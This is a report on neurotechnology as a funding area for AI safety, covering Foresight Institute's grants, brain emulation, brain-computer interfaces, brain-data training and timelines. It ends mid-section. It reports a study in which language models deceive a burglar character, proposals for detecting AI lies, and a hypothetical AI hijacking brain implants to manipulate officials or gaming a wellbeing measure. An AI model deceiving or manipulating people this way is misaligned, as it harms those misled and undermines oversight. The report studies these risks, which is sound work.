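# Neurotechnology as a funding area for AI safety

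## What has the Foresight Institute offered to fund, and why?

Neurotechnology is any tool that directly observes or changes the state of a nervous system from outside. Examples include electrodes that read activity in the motor cortex and magnetic coils that stimulate it through the skull. Most people who build such tools want to treat disease or learn how brains work. A much smaller group hopes to use them to lower the risk that humans lose control of advanced AI. Since August 2023, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area, has offered grants for that purpose.

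Most of the discussion is about two technologies. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that connects a brain to a computer and reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human brain. Max Schons, who led a recent report on the field, says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that large language models are in a sense brain simulators, whereas an emulation replicates the architecture that produced the behaviour.

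To copy that architecture, researchers need to map how a brain's neurons connect. This work is called connectomics, and the resulting map is a connectome. Mapping is slow because the parts are so small. The gap between two neurons at a synapse, for example, is about 20 nanometres wide. Collins (2026) writes in *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* that existing methods cannot yet map an entire mammalian brain in reasonable time. A lo-fi emulation, a cheaper model that engineers train on behaviour and neural recordings, avoids most of this work because it does not copy the brain's full structure.

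Foresight originally argued for funding brain research so that emulation, which it saw as a protective technology, would arrive before unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, and it is unaligned if its goals conflict with human values. Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones in this way is called differential technology development.

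### The launch in 2023

The Foresight Institute, founded in 1986, backs work that it considers too early or too interdisciplinary for established funders (Rao, 2024, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*). Its chief executive, Allison Duettmann, started the AI safety grants and ran them with co-directors Beatrice Erkers and Niamh Peren. With money from an outside donor, Foresight expected to give away $1–1.2 million a year across three areas: neurotechnology, computer security, and the study of how many AIs and people might coexist safely. The later totals below also cover all three areas, and Foresight's announcements do not state neurotechnology's share.

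In its launch text, the Foresight Institute hoped that brain emulation, or a lo-fi substitute, could advance fast enough to cause "a re-ordering of technology arrival". If software minds already existed when AGI appeared, the AGI would not be the only powerful software. On this account, the minds would have human values because they came from human brains. Foresight also invited proposals to investigate why the area might be bad to fund.

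The Foresight Institute soon sought more money for the program through Manifund, a website where projects raise charitable funds in public. In its application, it reported that it had funded 10 projects for a total of $440,000. It had found 12 more worthy of support but could not fund them; together they had asked for between $890,000 and $3.1 million. The 10 funded applicants had often received the bottom of the range they requested, and Foresight thought they could have used $2.4 million well. These figures come from a fundraising appeal, and the judgement that the 12 were worthy is Foresight's own. The figures also cover all three areas, so they do not show how many good neurotechnology proposals went unfunded.

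The same application listed two ways the program might fail. The projects might go worse than expected or run into obstacles, or the chosen areas might not matter to AI safety, in which case even a successful project would achieve little. The second risk is greater for neurotechnology than for computer security, because a better-secured AI system is of some use under most views of the future, while a better brain map makes AI safer only if many further steps also succeed.

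At this stage, Foresight wanted to offer much more than small grants. Its May 2024 workshop in Berkeley brought together some 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders. Rao's account of the workshop includes a proposed $20 million program of emulation grants and a grand prize, and announces a $1 million prize for a lo-fi emulation of a mouse brain. Foresight Institute's 2026 appeal to donors, *Fund the science and technology of the future*, includes neither the $20 million program nor the $1 million prize among its programs and prizes.

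### From emulated minds to enhanced people

In November 2024 the Foresight Institute raised its total yearly funding to $1.5–2 million and added a fourth area, the automation of research and forecasting. It also renamed the brain work "Neurotech to integrate with or compete against AGI". It intended BCIs to improve human thinking or help people work with AGI, and thought emulations might serve as general intelligences that people could understand and align more easily. In the 2023 text, emulation would arrive early enough to change the order of events. The new name fits a different picture, because people can integrate with AGI or compete against it only once it exists.

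The budget then more than doubled, to $4.5–5.5 million a year over the same four areas, according to Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025). Past grants had ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000. Foresight contrasted its program with the work of the many funders who focus on aligning AI systems. It would emphasise "strengthening human capabilities" through neurotechnology, alongside automated research and secure cooperation, and would not fund general alignment research. Because Foresight expected AGI soon, it gave priority to projects with concrete milestones within one to three years, a timeline poorly suited to human brain emulation.

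By May the heading had become "Neurotechnology to enhance or compete with AGI", in Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025), and the bar for proposals outside its specific requests had gone up. For the round that closed on 30 June, the Foresight Institute asked for four kinds of brain-related project:

- AI models that researchers fine-tune on neural and behavioural data
- lo-fi emulations
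- secure BCIs for work between people and AI
- AI architectures and interpretability tools that borrow from biology

On its page for this area, *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, the Foresight Institute told applicants that it preferred functional approaches such as lo-fi emulation to "costly long-term research". Its list of work to fund does not include full-fidelity emulation.

That page also gives the fullest version of the new reasoning. Foresight argued that the human brain is the only working example of a general intelligence that stays aligned with human values, so AI developers should study how it produces empathy and causal understanding and build systems with similar properties. It also argued that neurotechnology could help people keep control as machines surpass them. The claim about the brain is close to true by definition, since human values are whatever values humans have,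 and plenty of people with ordinary brains do terrible things. Much of the proposed work would also fall outside neurotechnology in the strict sense, because an AI architecture that borrows an idea from the cortex doesn't observe or change anyone's nervous system.

Foresight soon told applicants, in a notice on the same page, that it was shifting the program's focus and would fund only "a small number of exceptional projects" in the third quarter of 2025.

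### The research hubs and the 2026 call

*We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin*, a Foresight Institute newsletter from November 2025, announced two hubs that would combine grants with office space and computing power from early 2026. The institute would favour projects that relied mainly on AI and people who intended to work at a hub. Applicants who wanted just the money would receive it only in exceptional cases.

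The hubs had seven focus areas, one of which covered neuroscience, BCIs and WBE together. The Foresight Institute wanted this work "for its potential to improve humanity's defensive position as AI advances". It did not explain what that position was or how a BCI would improve it. The phrase could cover smarter safety researchers, friendly emulations, or people who can keep up with machines. A funder who believed in only one of these could not tell whether the Institute meant that one.

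Less money was also available. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* gives a total of around $3 million a year, with typical grants of $10,000 to $100,000. Split evenly, that would be about $430,000 for each of seven areas, compared with roughly $1.25 million each under the 2025 budget. The real split was probably uneven, because Foresight planned larger grants for the areas closest to AI safety. It still counted neurotechnology among those areas, since it kept its safety criteria for brain research while waiving them for longevity research and nanotechnology.

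The 2026 donor appeal gives a higher figure of $2–5 million a year since August 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the $1–1.2 million the program initially planned on. The appeal lists longevity, nanotechnology and space under the same grants, so the figure may include more than AI safety.

Foresight's latest call closed on 31 October 2026 and has three parts: community-owned computing power, coordination and accountability, and "AI-first science". Whole brain emulation (WBE) is in the science part, alongside nanotechnology and life extension. The call's main page, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, describes this part as "the work a good AI transition makes possible". Read literally, this makes emulation a result of handling AI well, whereas the idea in 2023 was that emulation would help people handle it.

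Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* still gives safety as a reason to fund emulation. It calls emulation "a promising alternative to misaligned AI", a human-like intelligence that could be easier to interpret and align and could integrate with AGI or compete against it. The wording is nearly the same as in November 2024. The RFP first lists other benefits, including medicine, digital longevity and space exploration, which Foresight considers enough to justify enthusiasm by themselves, with progress in AGI adding urgency. Reducing existential risk from AI also remains a selection criterion, but the same criteria are listed under nanotechnology and life extension, so they are weak evidence of why Foresight funds emulation in particular.

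The call again covers high-fidelity as well as lo-fi emulation. Its example projects include better brain preservation, cheaper connectomics and scalable ways to collect neural and behavioural data. BCIs, which had shared an area with emulation since 2023, have no entry of their own in the science part. Grants typically run from $30,000 to $100,000, and Foresight does not state a yearly total. Review takes about three months, so decisions should come around the end of January 2027.

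### What the grants have produced

Logan Collins, a biomedical engineer at Washington University in St. Louis, received $20,000, which funded his entire project. He wants to make connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, fast enough for human brains. Foresight was interested because such maps might explain empathy, motivation and decision-making well enough to help people design AI more closely aligned with human interests.

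The method combines two existing ones, X-ray microscopy and tissue expansion. X-ray microscopes at a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, can scan up to half a cubic millimetre of tissue a minute, but at that speed they can't record details smaller than about 300 nanometres. Tracing neurons requires detail of roughly 10 to 20 nanometres, so Collins first has the tissue infused with a gel that swells in water. If the tissue grows twentyfold in every direction, a 300-nanometre pixel covers what used to be 15 nanometres. Swollen tissue interacts only weakly with X-rays, so it needs a metal stain.

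Collins tried this on mouse cortex with a gold stain and an ordinary laboratory X-ray microscope. The tissue had expanded 18-fold but shrank to about eightfold after staining. The scan showed cell bodies, apparently the first biological features imaged by X-ray in expanded tissue. They appeared as dark spots because the gold had settled more thickly around them than in them. The scan showed none of the fine branches that carry the connections a connectome maps. A synchrotron beam would also destroy the gel unless the sample were frozen, which Collins has not yet tried.

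This is a respectable result for $20,000, and Collins is candid about how early it is. It is still far from the hope he described at the 2024 workshop, of potentially imaging a whole human connectome in a year. Expanding tissue tenfold in each direction multiplies its volume by a thousand, so at half a cubic millimetre a minute, one machine would take more than 4,000 years to image a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Larger detectors would have to make up most of that difference.

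AE Studio, a technology company that also sponsored the 2024 workshop, used Foresight's support for work much closer to mainstream AI safety. The work drew on a finding from the neuroscience of empathy that the brain's responses to one's own experience and to other people's overlap more than average in unusually altruistic people and less in people with psychopathic traits. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) asked whether more overlap would make a language model more honest. They gave the model pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they concerned the model itself or a character named Bob, measured the difference in its internal activity, and trained it to reduce that difference.

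The main test has the model recommend a room to Bob, a burglar. Sending him to the room with the cheap item counts as deception. The smallest of three models, with 7 billion parameters, deceived him in 73.6% of cases before training and about 17% after. The rate fell from 100% to roughly 9% for the model with 27 billion parameters, and from 100% to roughly 3% for the one with 78 billion. Simply telling the models to be honest had almost no effect. General ability fell slightly in the two larger models.

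These are large effects on a narrow test. The training prompts also featured Bob, a theft and a choice of rooms, so they closely resembled the test. When Carauleanu and colleagues switched to a treasure hunt, deception disappeared in the two larger models but fell only from 100% to 99.7% in the smallest. It is not known whether the method would work on a far more capable model with its own reasons to deceive. Among the results from Foresight's neurotechnology grants, this one bears most directly on AI safety, but the work was not itself neurotechnology. It took only an idea from neuroscience, and nobody recorded from or stimulated a brain.

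Other grants are further from producing results. Ed Boyden of MIT and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania received seed funding for a plan to control and measure each of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and work out how each turns its inputs into outputs. The Foresight Institute describes this as groundwork for emulation and for AI that people can predict and control. Catalin Mitelut, then at New York University and the University of Basel, set out to model rodents from detailed recordings of their behaviour and to devise a Turing test to judge how good the models are. Foresight also helped fund the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the survey that Schons led.

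The program's wording gives BCIs a prominent place, but they barely appear in the published examples. Only one project centres on them. It reviews whether BCIs could give people real-time oversight of AI within about five years, and includes a roadmap for further research.

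## How is brain research supposed to make AI safer?

Supporters of brain research have proposed four main routes to safer AI: copying trustworthy people, training AI on recordings of brain activity, borrowing parts of the brain's design, and improving people or connecting them to machines. Many of the arguments come from Milan Cvitkovic, whom Protocol Labs' *The Transformative Power of Neurotechnology* describes as the founder and chief executive of Integral Neurotechnologies.

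In January 2023, 16 researchers spent two hours ranking ideas of this kind. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports that they expected the technologies that would help alignment most to be the least feasible and the slowest to develop. Small groups made these rankings quickly, so they are weak forecasts, but the trade-off is real. Emulation would change the most if it worked, but it is the furthest from working. Engineers can already train models on brain data, though this has produced few safety results so far.

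### Copying a trusted person

Under the emulation proposal, grants would pay for better brain maps and recordings, which engineers would use to build a working copy of a particular person. The copy would keep that person's values and skills and would work on AI safety, perhaps alongside many duplicates of itself. Some supporters would also enhance the copy step by step, so that the first superhuman intelligence would have started out as a human being. Others would study the copy as a working example of human values.

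Cvitkovic points out that a perfect emulation of a human brain is by definition aligned with at least one human's values. But this guarantees alignment only with the person copied, and people would find it hard to agree on who that should be. Even a copy of a kind and sensible person might not stay that way, because it would live in circumstances that no human has ever faced.

The guarantee also covers only a perfect copy, which is the route's weakest point. In a 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for the arrival of AGI, one sceptic divides the work into scanning how one person's neurons connect and finding the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time. The rules for the first few seconds look manageable and seem to tolerate damage, since patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak.

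The rules for learning, which operate over hours and days, are much less well understood and much more delicate. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines (a class of sedative) impair memory formation, and a difference of one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. A copy with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore resemble the original person after long exposure to a drug, recognisable but with a different temperament. The sceptic says, more bluntly, that the copy might be "effectively drunk or insane". Scanning destroys the brain, so nobody could check the copy against the living original.

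Most existing demonstrations avoid this problem by keeping the connections between neurons fixed. An emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it can't learn or form memories, so it would be useless as a safety researcher.

The sceptic also doubts that an accurate copy would deserve more trust than an AI, because developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person and will have put far more effort into designing and testing the model. This objection is less convincing than the one about errors. Engineers could also inspect an emulation closely, by recording every simulated neuron and rerunning the emulation from a saved state. They would struggle to interpret what they saw, but the same is true of language models. And an AI that is easier to inspect than a person could still be unsafe.

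The more ambitious uses have the same problem with errors. Even a small dose of a drug can change someone's personality, and making that person far more intelligent is a much larger intervention with less predictable effects. Researchers can already learn about human values by interviewing living people, whereas making a copy to study would kill the person copied. Language models have also learned a great deal of human moral reasoning from text.

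Lo-fi emulation, which Foresight came to prefer, avoids the destructive scan but loses the guarantee that the model shares the person's values. It shares them only as far as it imitates the person's behaviour accurately. The sceptic thinks engineers could probably compress a few seconds of an emulation's behaviour into a model that needs less compute, but is much less confident about how its beliefs would develop over months or years. The same doubt applies to a model trained directly on a living person, and it matters because safety work depends on long-run judgement.

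### Training AI on brain data

People usually tell developers what they value through words, ratings or votes. Cvitkovic proposes also collecting evidence from the brain. A wearable scanner might detect moral intuitions and doubts that its user never puts into words, while smart glasses record the situation that provoked them. Better measurements might also separate a moral judgment from the excuses people make for themselves. He would measure wellbeing this way too, because people are poor at remembering and predicting their own.

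With enough data, developers could train models to predict individual people's moral judgments. Cvitkovic suggests that if the models' errors were much smaller than the usual differences between people, a large group of these models could serve as a "moral parliament" for an advanced AI. Real people would probably be too slow to do this.

Some of this research needs no new hardware. A commenter on the workshop summary suggests collecting signs of disgust or fear from many people, using scalp electrodes or a watch that measures the skin's electrical response. Developers could then test whether these signals guide a model better than feedback from another AI. The experiment would be cheap and give a clear answer, a combination that is rare in this field.

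The main objection is that an AI could predict every judgment in the dataset and still pursue something else. A commenter on *Brain computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI* asks for an actual explanation of how BCIs would help alignment, and rejects the idea that alignment is hard because AI would struggle to understand human values. If developers made measured wellbeing part of the AI's goal, it might learn to raise the measurement without improving anyone's life, a danger Cvitkovic acknowledges.

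#### Making a model resemble a brain

Brain-aligned fine-tuning is a more direct attempt to change the AI itself. Volunteers read a text in a scanner, and the model processes the same text. A small added component tries to predict the volunteers' brain activity from the model's internal activity. Training then adjusts the model to reduce two kinds of error at once:

total loss = task loss + λ × brain mismatch

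The task loss measures how badly the model performs its ordinary task, such as predicting words. The brain mismatch measures how badly the model's internal activity predicts the brain recordings. The developer chooses the weight λ, which sets how much the brain mismatch counts relative to the task loss.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) tested whether this resemblance matters for language ability. The study used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. In one dataset, eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time, and about 40 minutes of scanning produced 1,211 brain images per person. In the other, six people read 11 stories from a radio programme. The researchers trained versions of three small language models, the largest with about a billion parameters, using a weight of 0.1 for the language loss and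 10 for the brain loss.

Merlin and Toneva made three versions of each model. They trained the first to match the brain recordings better and the second to match them worse, while trying to preserve its ability to predict words. They trained the third, a control, the same way as the second, but shuffled the brain recordings so that they no longer corresponded to the text. They then compared the versions on more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, reasoning and other language skills.

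The versions that matched the brain worse did worse than the controls overall, although the results for GPT-2, one of the three base models, were weak or inconsistent. The versions that matched the brain better did better than the controls in every setting. That may be partly because the controls had gone through training designed to remove information and the better-matched versions had not. Compared with the original models, which had received no extra training, the better-matched versions did better in most settings and worse in some.

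Brain recordings therefore contain something that helps a small model with language, but the experiment doesn't test honesty, obedience or any other safety property, and a model that is better at grammar is not obviously safer. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) is more relevant to safety because it links a model's resemblance to the early visual cortex with resistance to sycophantic manipulation, where a user pushes the model to agree with something false. It also cites a study of 118 vision models by Hoak and colleagues, in which the more human-like models tended to be harder to fool with tiny changes to an image. The strength of that relationship depended on how the researchers measured human-likeness, and a correlation across existing models can't show that training on brain data would produce the same benefit.

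Brain data is also expensive compared with ordinary training examples. *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (Pitkow, 2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to calculate how many ordinary examples a brain recording is worth. The answer depends on how closely the brain signal tracks the task, how noisy both kinds of data are, and how many recordings the developer already has. Recordings can help substantially when conditions change after training, if the AI system learns from them what to ignore. The value of brain data on moral judgments therefore depends heavily on how cleanly a scanner can detect those judgments.

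#### Does a lie detector for AI need a brain?

Cvitkovic also wants to compare how people and AIs reach their answers. Researchers would ask both the same difficult moral question, then check whether the AI's computations resembled the person's. They would first need to understand how the person's brain activity produces a moral judgment.

Joseph Emerson applies this idea to deception in *Discovering latent knowledge in the human brain part 1*, and credits Cvitkovic with many of the arguments. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector for AI requires a definition of belief. Researchers can test such a definition in humans, because they can ask people what they believe.

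Emerson proposes starting with a method that Burns and colleagues published in 2022. They gave a language model pairs of statements and their negations, and found a pattern in its internal activity that tracked which statement was true, even when the model's answers were false. Emerson would look for a similar pattern in the brains of people who are telling the truth, and then in people who are lying. If people can hide the pattern by thinking about something else, developers should worry that an advanced AI could do the same.

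Emerson also raises the best objection to this plan, in a comment on Cvitkovic's essay *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment*. Emerson suggests that developers could define deception by behaviour alone: a system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs while pursuing some goal other than the truth. They could then find and remove whatever inside the model produces this behaviour, without asking whether the model has beliefs. This definition would cover, for example, a language model that gives false answers because it is playing a character, which a definition based on human lying could miss.

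Emerson's longer post contains a partial reply. As AI becomes more capable, people may be unable to check whether its statements are true, and a clever deceiver can mislead with true statements. This is a good reason to look inside the AI but a weaker one to look inside a brain, since a detector that works on humans will work on AI only if beliefs take a similar form in both. Another commenter on Cvitkovic's essay adds that the field needs theories and insights from neuroscience as well as better tools. This seems right, because more detailed scans won't establish what a belief is.

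### Borrowing from the brain's design

Researchers don't need to copy a person or train on anyone's recordings to learn from the brain. They could identify how it achieves some useful property, turn the mechanism into an algorithm, and build that into an AI. A group of neuroscientists and AI researchers published a roadmap for this kind of work in 2024, with seven proposals:

- reverse-engineer the senses, so that AI perception becomes harder to fool
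- build "digital twins" of brains and bodies from recordings of neural activity and behaviour
- simulate brains in biophysical detail, using connectomes and recordings
- scale up models that treat thinking as reasoning about probabilities
- fine-tune AI systems on brain data
- infer the goals and rewards that guide the brain's learning
- use methods from neuroscience to interpret AI systems, and the reverse

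The digital twins and detailed simulations overlap with emulation, and the fine-tuning proposal has the problems described above. The remaining four proposals require less understanding of the brain. For instance, researchers would only need to understand part of the visual system to make an AI's vision more robust.

The roadmap proposes copying only selected human features, such as robust perception, cooperation and the ability to understand other minds, because people often behave badly. Cvitkovic similarly suggests that if separate circuits control exploration and self-preservation, engineers might reproduce the exploration circuits and leave out those for self-preservation.

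Selective copying works only if researchers know which features produce safe behaviour and can separate them from the rest. They mostly don't know this yet. For example, an essay in The Transmitter says neuroscientists can't yet explain why the tiny image changes that fool AI don't fool people, how the brain balances competing rewards, or how people simulate other minds well enough to cooperate. These are close to the questions a safety researcher would most want answered.

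According to the roadmap, one cause is a shortage of data and tools. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power behind AI doubles every six to ten months. Researchers also lack a theory of when a brain-inspired feature makes AI safer. And the relevant researchers work in separate fields, so those who study the brain's wiring, for example, rarely work with those who study how it represents information.

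Companies that build advanced AI would still have to adopt any successful discovery. They are more likely to adopt one that fits their existing systems than one that requires a new architecture. The self-other overlap work that Foresight helped fund has an advantage here because it needs only a short round of extra training on an ordinary language model. A new reward system modelled on the brain would take developers much more work.

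### Improving people and connecting them to AI

The last route is to help the people who deal with AI think better, which would lead to faster safety research or wiser decisions about AI. Cvitkovic imagines devices that warn users when they fall for a cognitive bias, show them which memories support a belief, or calm an unwanted emotional reaction. Participants in the 2023 workshop suggested that safety researchers might share concepts directly from brain to brain, according to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*.

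Existing devices mainly treat illness. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes how people who can't speak once had to spell out words letter by letter with a brain-computer interface, and how some can now produce conversational text and natural-sounding speech with help from AI. Restoring speech is very different from making a healthy scientist think better. A healthy person already has a fast way to use a computer, and would need a large benefit to justify brain surgery.

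The limited number of connections is another obstacle. One participant in the discussion of the workshop summary estimates that electrodes suitable for people within five years will have hundreds or thousands of channels, or tens of thousands at best. Electrodes also damage tissue. The Utah array, a common research implant, destroys about 200 neurons for each one it records. Ultrasound and light may eventually do better, but ultrasound normally blurs details smaller than about 100 micrometres, and brain tissue scatters light.

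AE Studio, the company behind the self-other overlap work, once planned to use profits from its consulting business to develop BCIs that would help people solve alignment. In December 2023, despite its expertise in BCIs, it announced that it was shifting towards technical alignment research because it expected advanced AI sooner and thought this research would help more quickly.

A closer partnership between people and AI might need less enhancement. Cvitkovic describes hybrid systems in which real human brains make the important decisions or set the goals. Such hybrids might be useful early on, though people usually assume that they would eventually lose to pure AI because the human part would slow them down. The workshop participants were unenthusiastic about "cyborgism", their name for merging human and machine abilities. They judged it difficult and slow, like the other ambitious ideas,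 but didn't expect it to help alignment much even if it succeeded.

Cvitkovic himself gives the strongest reason for caution. A device that can change what people feel or want gives an AI a new way to influence them. He imagines an AI taking over implants that officials use to control their impulses, then escalating a conflict between states by making those officials more reckless or vengeful. A device could also shift its users' values without an attacker, for instance by raising their earnings while slightly reducing their empathy. An authoritarian government might change people's values deliberately, and Cvitkovic raises the possibility of re-education camps that work 99% of the time.

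Cvitkovic's partial solution is to build devices that can read from the brain but not write to it. This would remove most of the danger, although an AI could still use the readings to learn whether its attempts at persuasion were working. He adds that an AI clever enough to do that might not need neurotechnology to cause a catastrophe. But enhancement needs both abilities, as *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* notes, while reading alone is enough to collect data. A ban on writing to the brain would therefore give up most of what makes enhancement attractive.

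Such a ban could still allow verified commitments. Cvitkovic suggests that if scanners could reliably detect lies, the companies that control the hardware for AGI could sell only to customers who proved they did not intend to build certain dangerous systems. Rival developers could also trust each other's promises more easily. But a sincere customer can change plans later, and the person in the scanner may not know what the rest of the company is doing.

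Reliable lie detection would also affect people far outside AI companies. *Don't Build Mindreading* gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who saved more than 1,000 Jews during the Holocaust by repeatedly lying to Nazi officials. A regime with mind-reading machines would have caught him. Cvitkovic notes that under the scheme he describes, developers could agree to scans without being coerced, but some governments that bought the same machine would coerce people into being scanned.

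## Could it arrive in time, and would more money help?

On current forecasts, AGI will arrive years before most new neurotechnology is in wide use, and decades before anyone emulates a human brain. Some uses of brain data need so few people that they might be ready sooner. More money could speed up parts of this work, but probably not by enough to change the order.

### How long do brain devices take?

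In 2022 Cvitkovic estimated how long neurotechnology would take by looking at earlier inventions. Surgeons first implanted electrodes to restore hearing in 1957, and cochlear implants took around 50 years to come into consistent use. Deep brain stimulators, which treat Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses, took about 40 years, and satisfying US regulators took roughly half of that time. Laser eye surgery became a standard procedure only about eight years after the first operation. A patient controlled an artificial hand through an implanted BCI in 2004, but by 2022 US regulators had still not approved a commercial implant of that kind.

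From these and other cases, Cvitkovic put the mean time from first demonstration in humans to wide adoption at 30 years. He would not be surprised if a particular technology took 20 years longer than that, or 20 years less. He estimated the mean by judgement rather than calculating it, and the definition of adoption varies between his cases. Most of the cases are inventions that succeeded, which probably makes the process look faster than it is.

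Neurotechnology might help safety research before it is widely adopted. For example, a scanner used on just one person could help developers train an AI to imitate that person's values, by giving them better access to the person's moral judgements. Neurotechnologies tend to take 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory to a successful demonstration in people. Cvitkovic therefore thought that, with a concerted effort, devices already in development could become useful for AI safety in 10 to 20 years. One candidate was ultrasound imaging, because prototypes were already ten times better than functional MRI in spatial detail, speed and sensitivity.

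An effort that began in 2022 would have produced results between 2032 and 2042. Many forecasters now expect AGI well before then. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026).

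Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. If they are right, brain tools from the 2030s could still help people live with AGI, but would come too late to influence how developers first build it. Only experiments that use existing scanners and sensors fit comfortably within Hassabis's timeline.

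### What would it take to emulate a brain?

The most detailed sceptical estimate for emulation comes from the 2026 memo discussed above, posted under the name djbinder. The author is almost certainly Damon Binder, a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The djbinder profile on the Effective Altruism Forum and AI Frontiers' *Damon Binder* both list a job at that organisation, earlier work at the Future of Humanity Institute and a doctorate in physics. Binder says the ideas are his own, but he made many of the rough calculations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which also wrote most of the appendices.

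Binder estimates the cost of scanning a brain separately from the cost of working out the rules its neurons follow. Technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into blocks, swell and stain each block, and photograph it under a microscope. Software would then trace every neuron through the images. Binder estimates that scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and cost around $4 billion. These figures assume that engineers can combine the detail of one existing method with the speed of another. With today's electron microscopes, the cost would be closer to $100 billion.

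The cost of learning the rules is harder to estimate, because nobody can watch in full detail as the connections in a living brain change. The microscopes that can see individual synapses across large volumes work on dead tissue, so they capture a single moment. Binder suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and preserving and examining them at different times. A million of these measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion, which is more than the scan. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation would need, because nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron.

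### Where do worms, flies and mice stand?

Researchers are still trying to emulate much smaller brains. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, surveyed progress up to September 2025, and Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives a shorter account from 2026. Together with Binder's memo, they give this picture:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models can do |
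|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | the whole nervous system, in about ten worms | about half | crawl in a simulated body, without learning |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brains, male and female | tens of thousands | reproduce some feeding and grooming responses |
| Mouse | about 70 million | a cubic millimetre of cortex, with checking under way | about a million | simulate parts of the cortex |

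The worm shows how slow progress can be. Scientists published its wiring in 1986 but still can't record all its neurons at once. A crawling worm twists its body and swings its head too quickly for current software to follow, so the best recordings come from immobilised worms. Without recordings of all the neurons together, modellers have to guess how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs.

The fly models are more impressive, though still narrow. In 2024 a group at UC Berkeley published a model that used the wiring of the entire fly brain. When the researchers fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons, the model's activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain to stop it interfering, and the model could not fly, socialise or learn. Schons argues that an emulation needs accurate wiring, realistic activity, the effects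 of hormones and some non-neuronal cells, and connections that change with experience. No model of any animal has all of these yet.

Mapping is improving faster than recording. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost more than $7 billion, mostly for people to correct the software's mistakes. Since then, Google has released a tracing tool that cuts this human work about eightyfold. Schons now thinks a first mouse connectome could take about five years and cost between $100 million and a few hundred million.

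The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on small animals. It would have to fall to about one cent to map a human connectome for $1 billion.

Cheaper maps don't solve the recording problem. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose collecting complete data on worms, flies and young zebrafish to learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then applying this to larger brains. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works, and every projected date for a human emulation depends on it.

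### When might a human emulation run, and at what cost?

Schons thinks researchers could emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these dates optimistic. The human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that, and the costs could easily be ten times higher.

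Foresight Institute lists Schons and Isaak Freeman, one of the report's co-authors, as grantees. That is a reason to check the forecast for optimism, but a grantee trying to impress a funder worried about AGI would be unlikely to predict a date as far off as the late 2040s. Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to reduce risks from AI, but is now less certain it would help because AI is developing so quickly.

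The first human emulation would also probably be generic, without any particular person's memories or personality, because researchers would have to combine data from many brains. Copying a trusted safety researcher would therefore be harder, and come later, than the emulation Schons dates to the late 2040s.

Running the copy would be expensive too. Binder estimates that one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. The main constraint is memory, because the computer has to store the state of each of the brain's roughly 170 trillion synapses, even though most are inactive at any moment. At $2 per chip per hour, an emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. It could run up to about five times as fast as a person, but Binder's central estimate is that an hour of its thinking would still cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a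 senior professional's time.

The range depends on how many weak synapses engineers can delete without changing how the brain behaves. Binder's figure of 40,000 chips assumes they delete none, while the lower figures assume savings that nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. Binder calculates that the hardware for one emulation could run more than a thousand copies of a current leading AI model. Computing will probably be much cheaper by the 2040s, but that would affect this comparison less, because AI would benefit from the same cheaper chips.

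### Is the field neglected?

Neglectedness is how little money and work a problem receives, and funders use it to judge how much an extra grant would add. Neurotechnology can look well resourced or very neglected, depending on what funders count.

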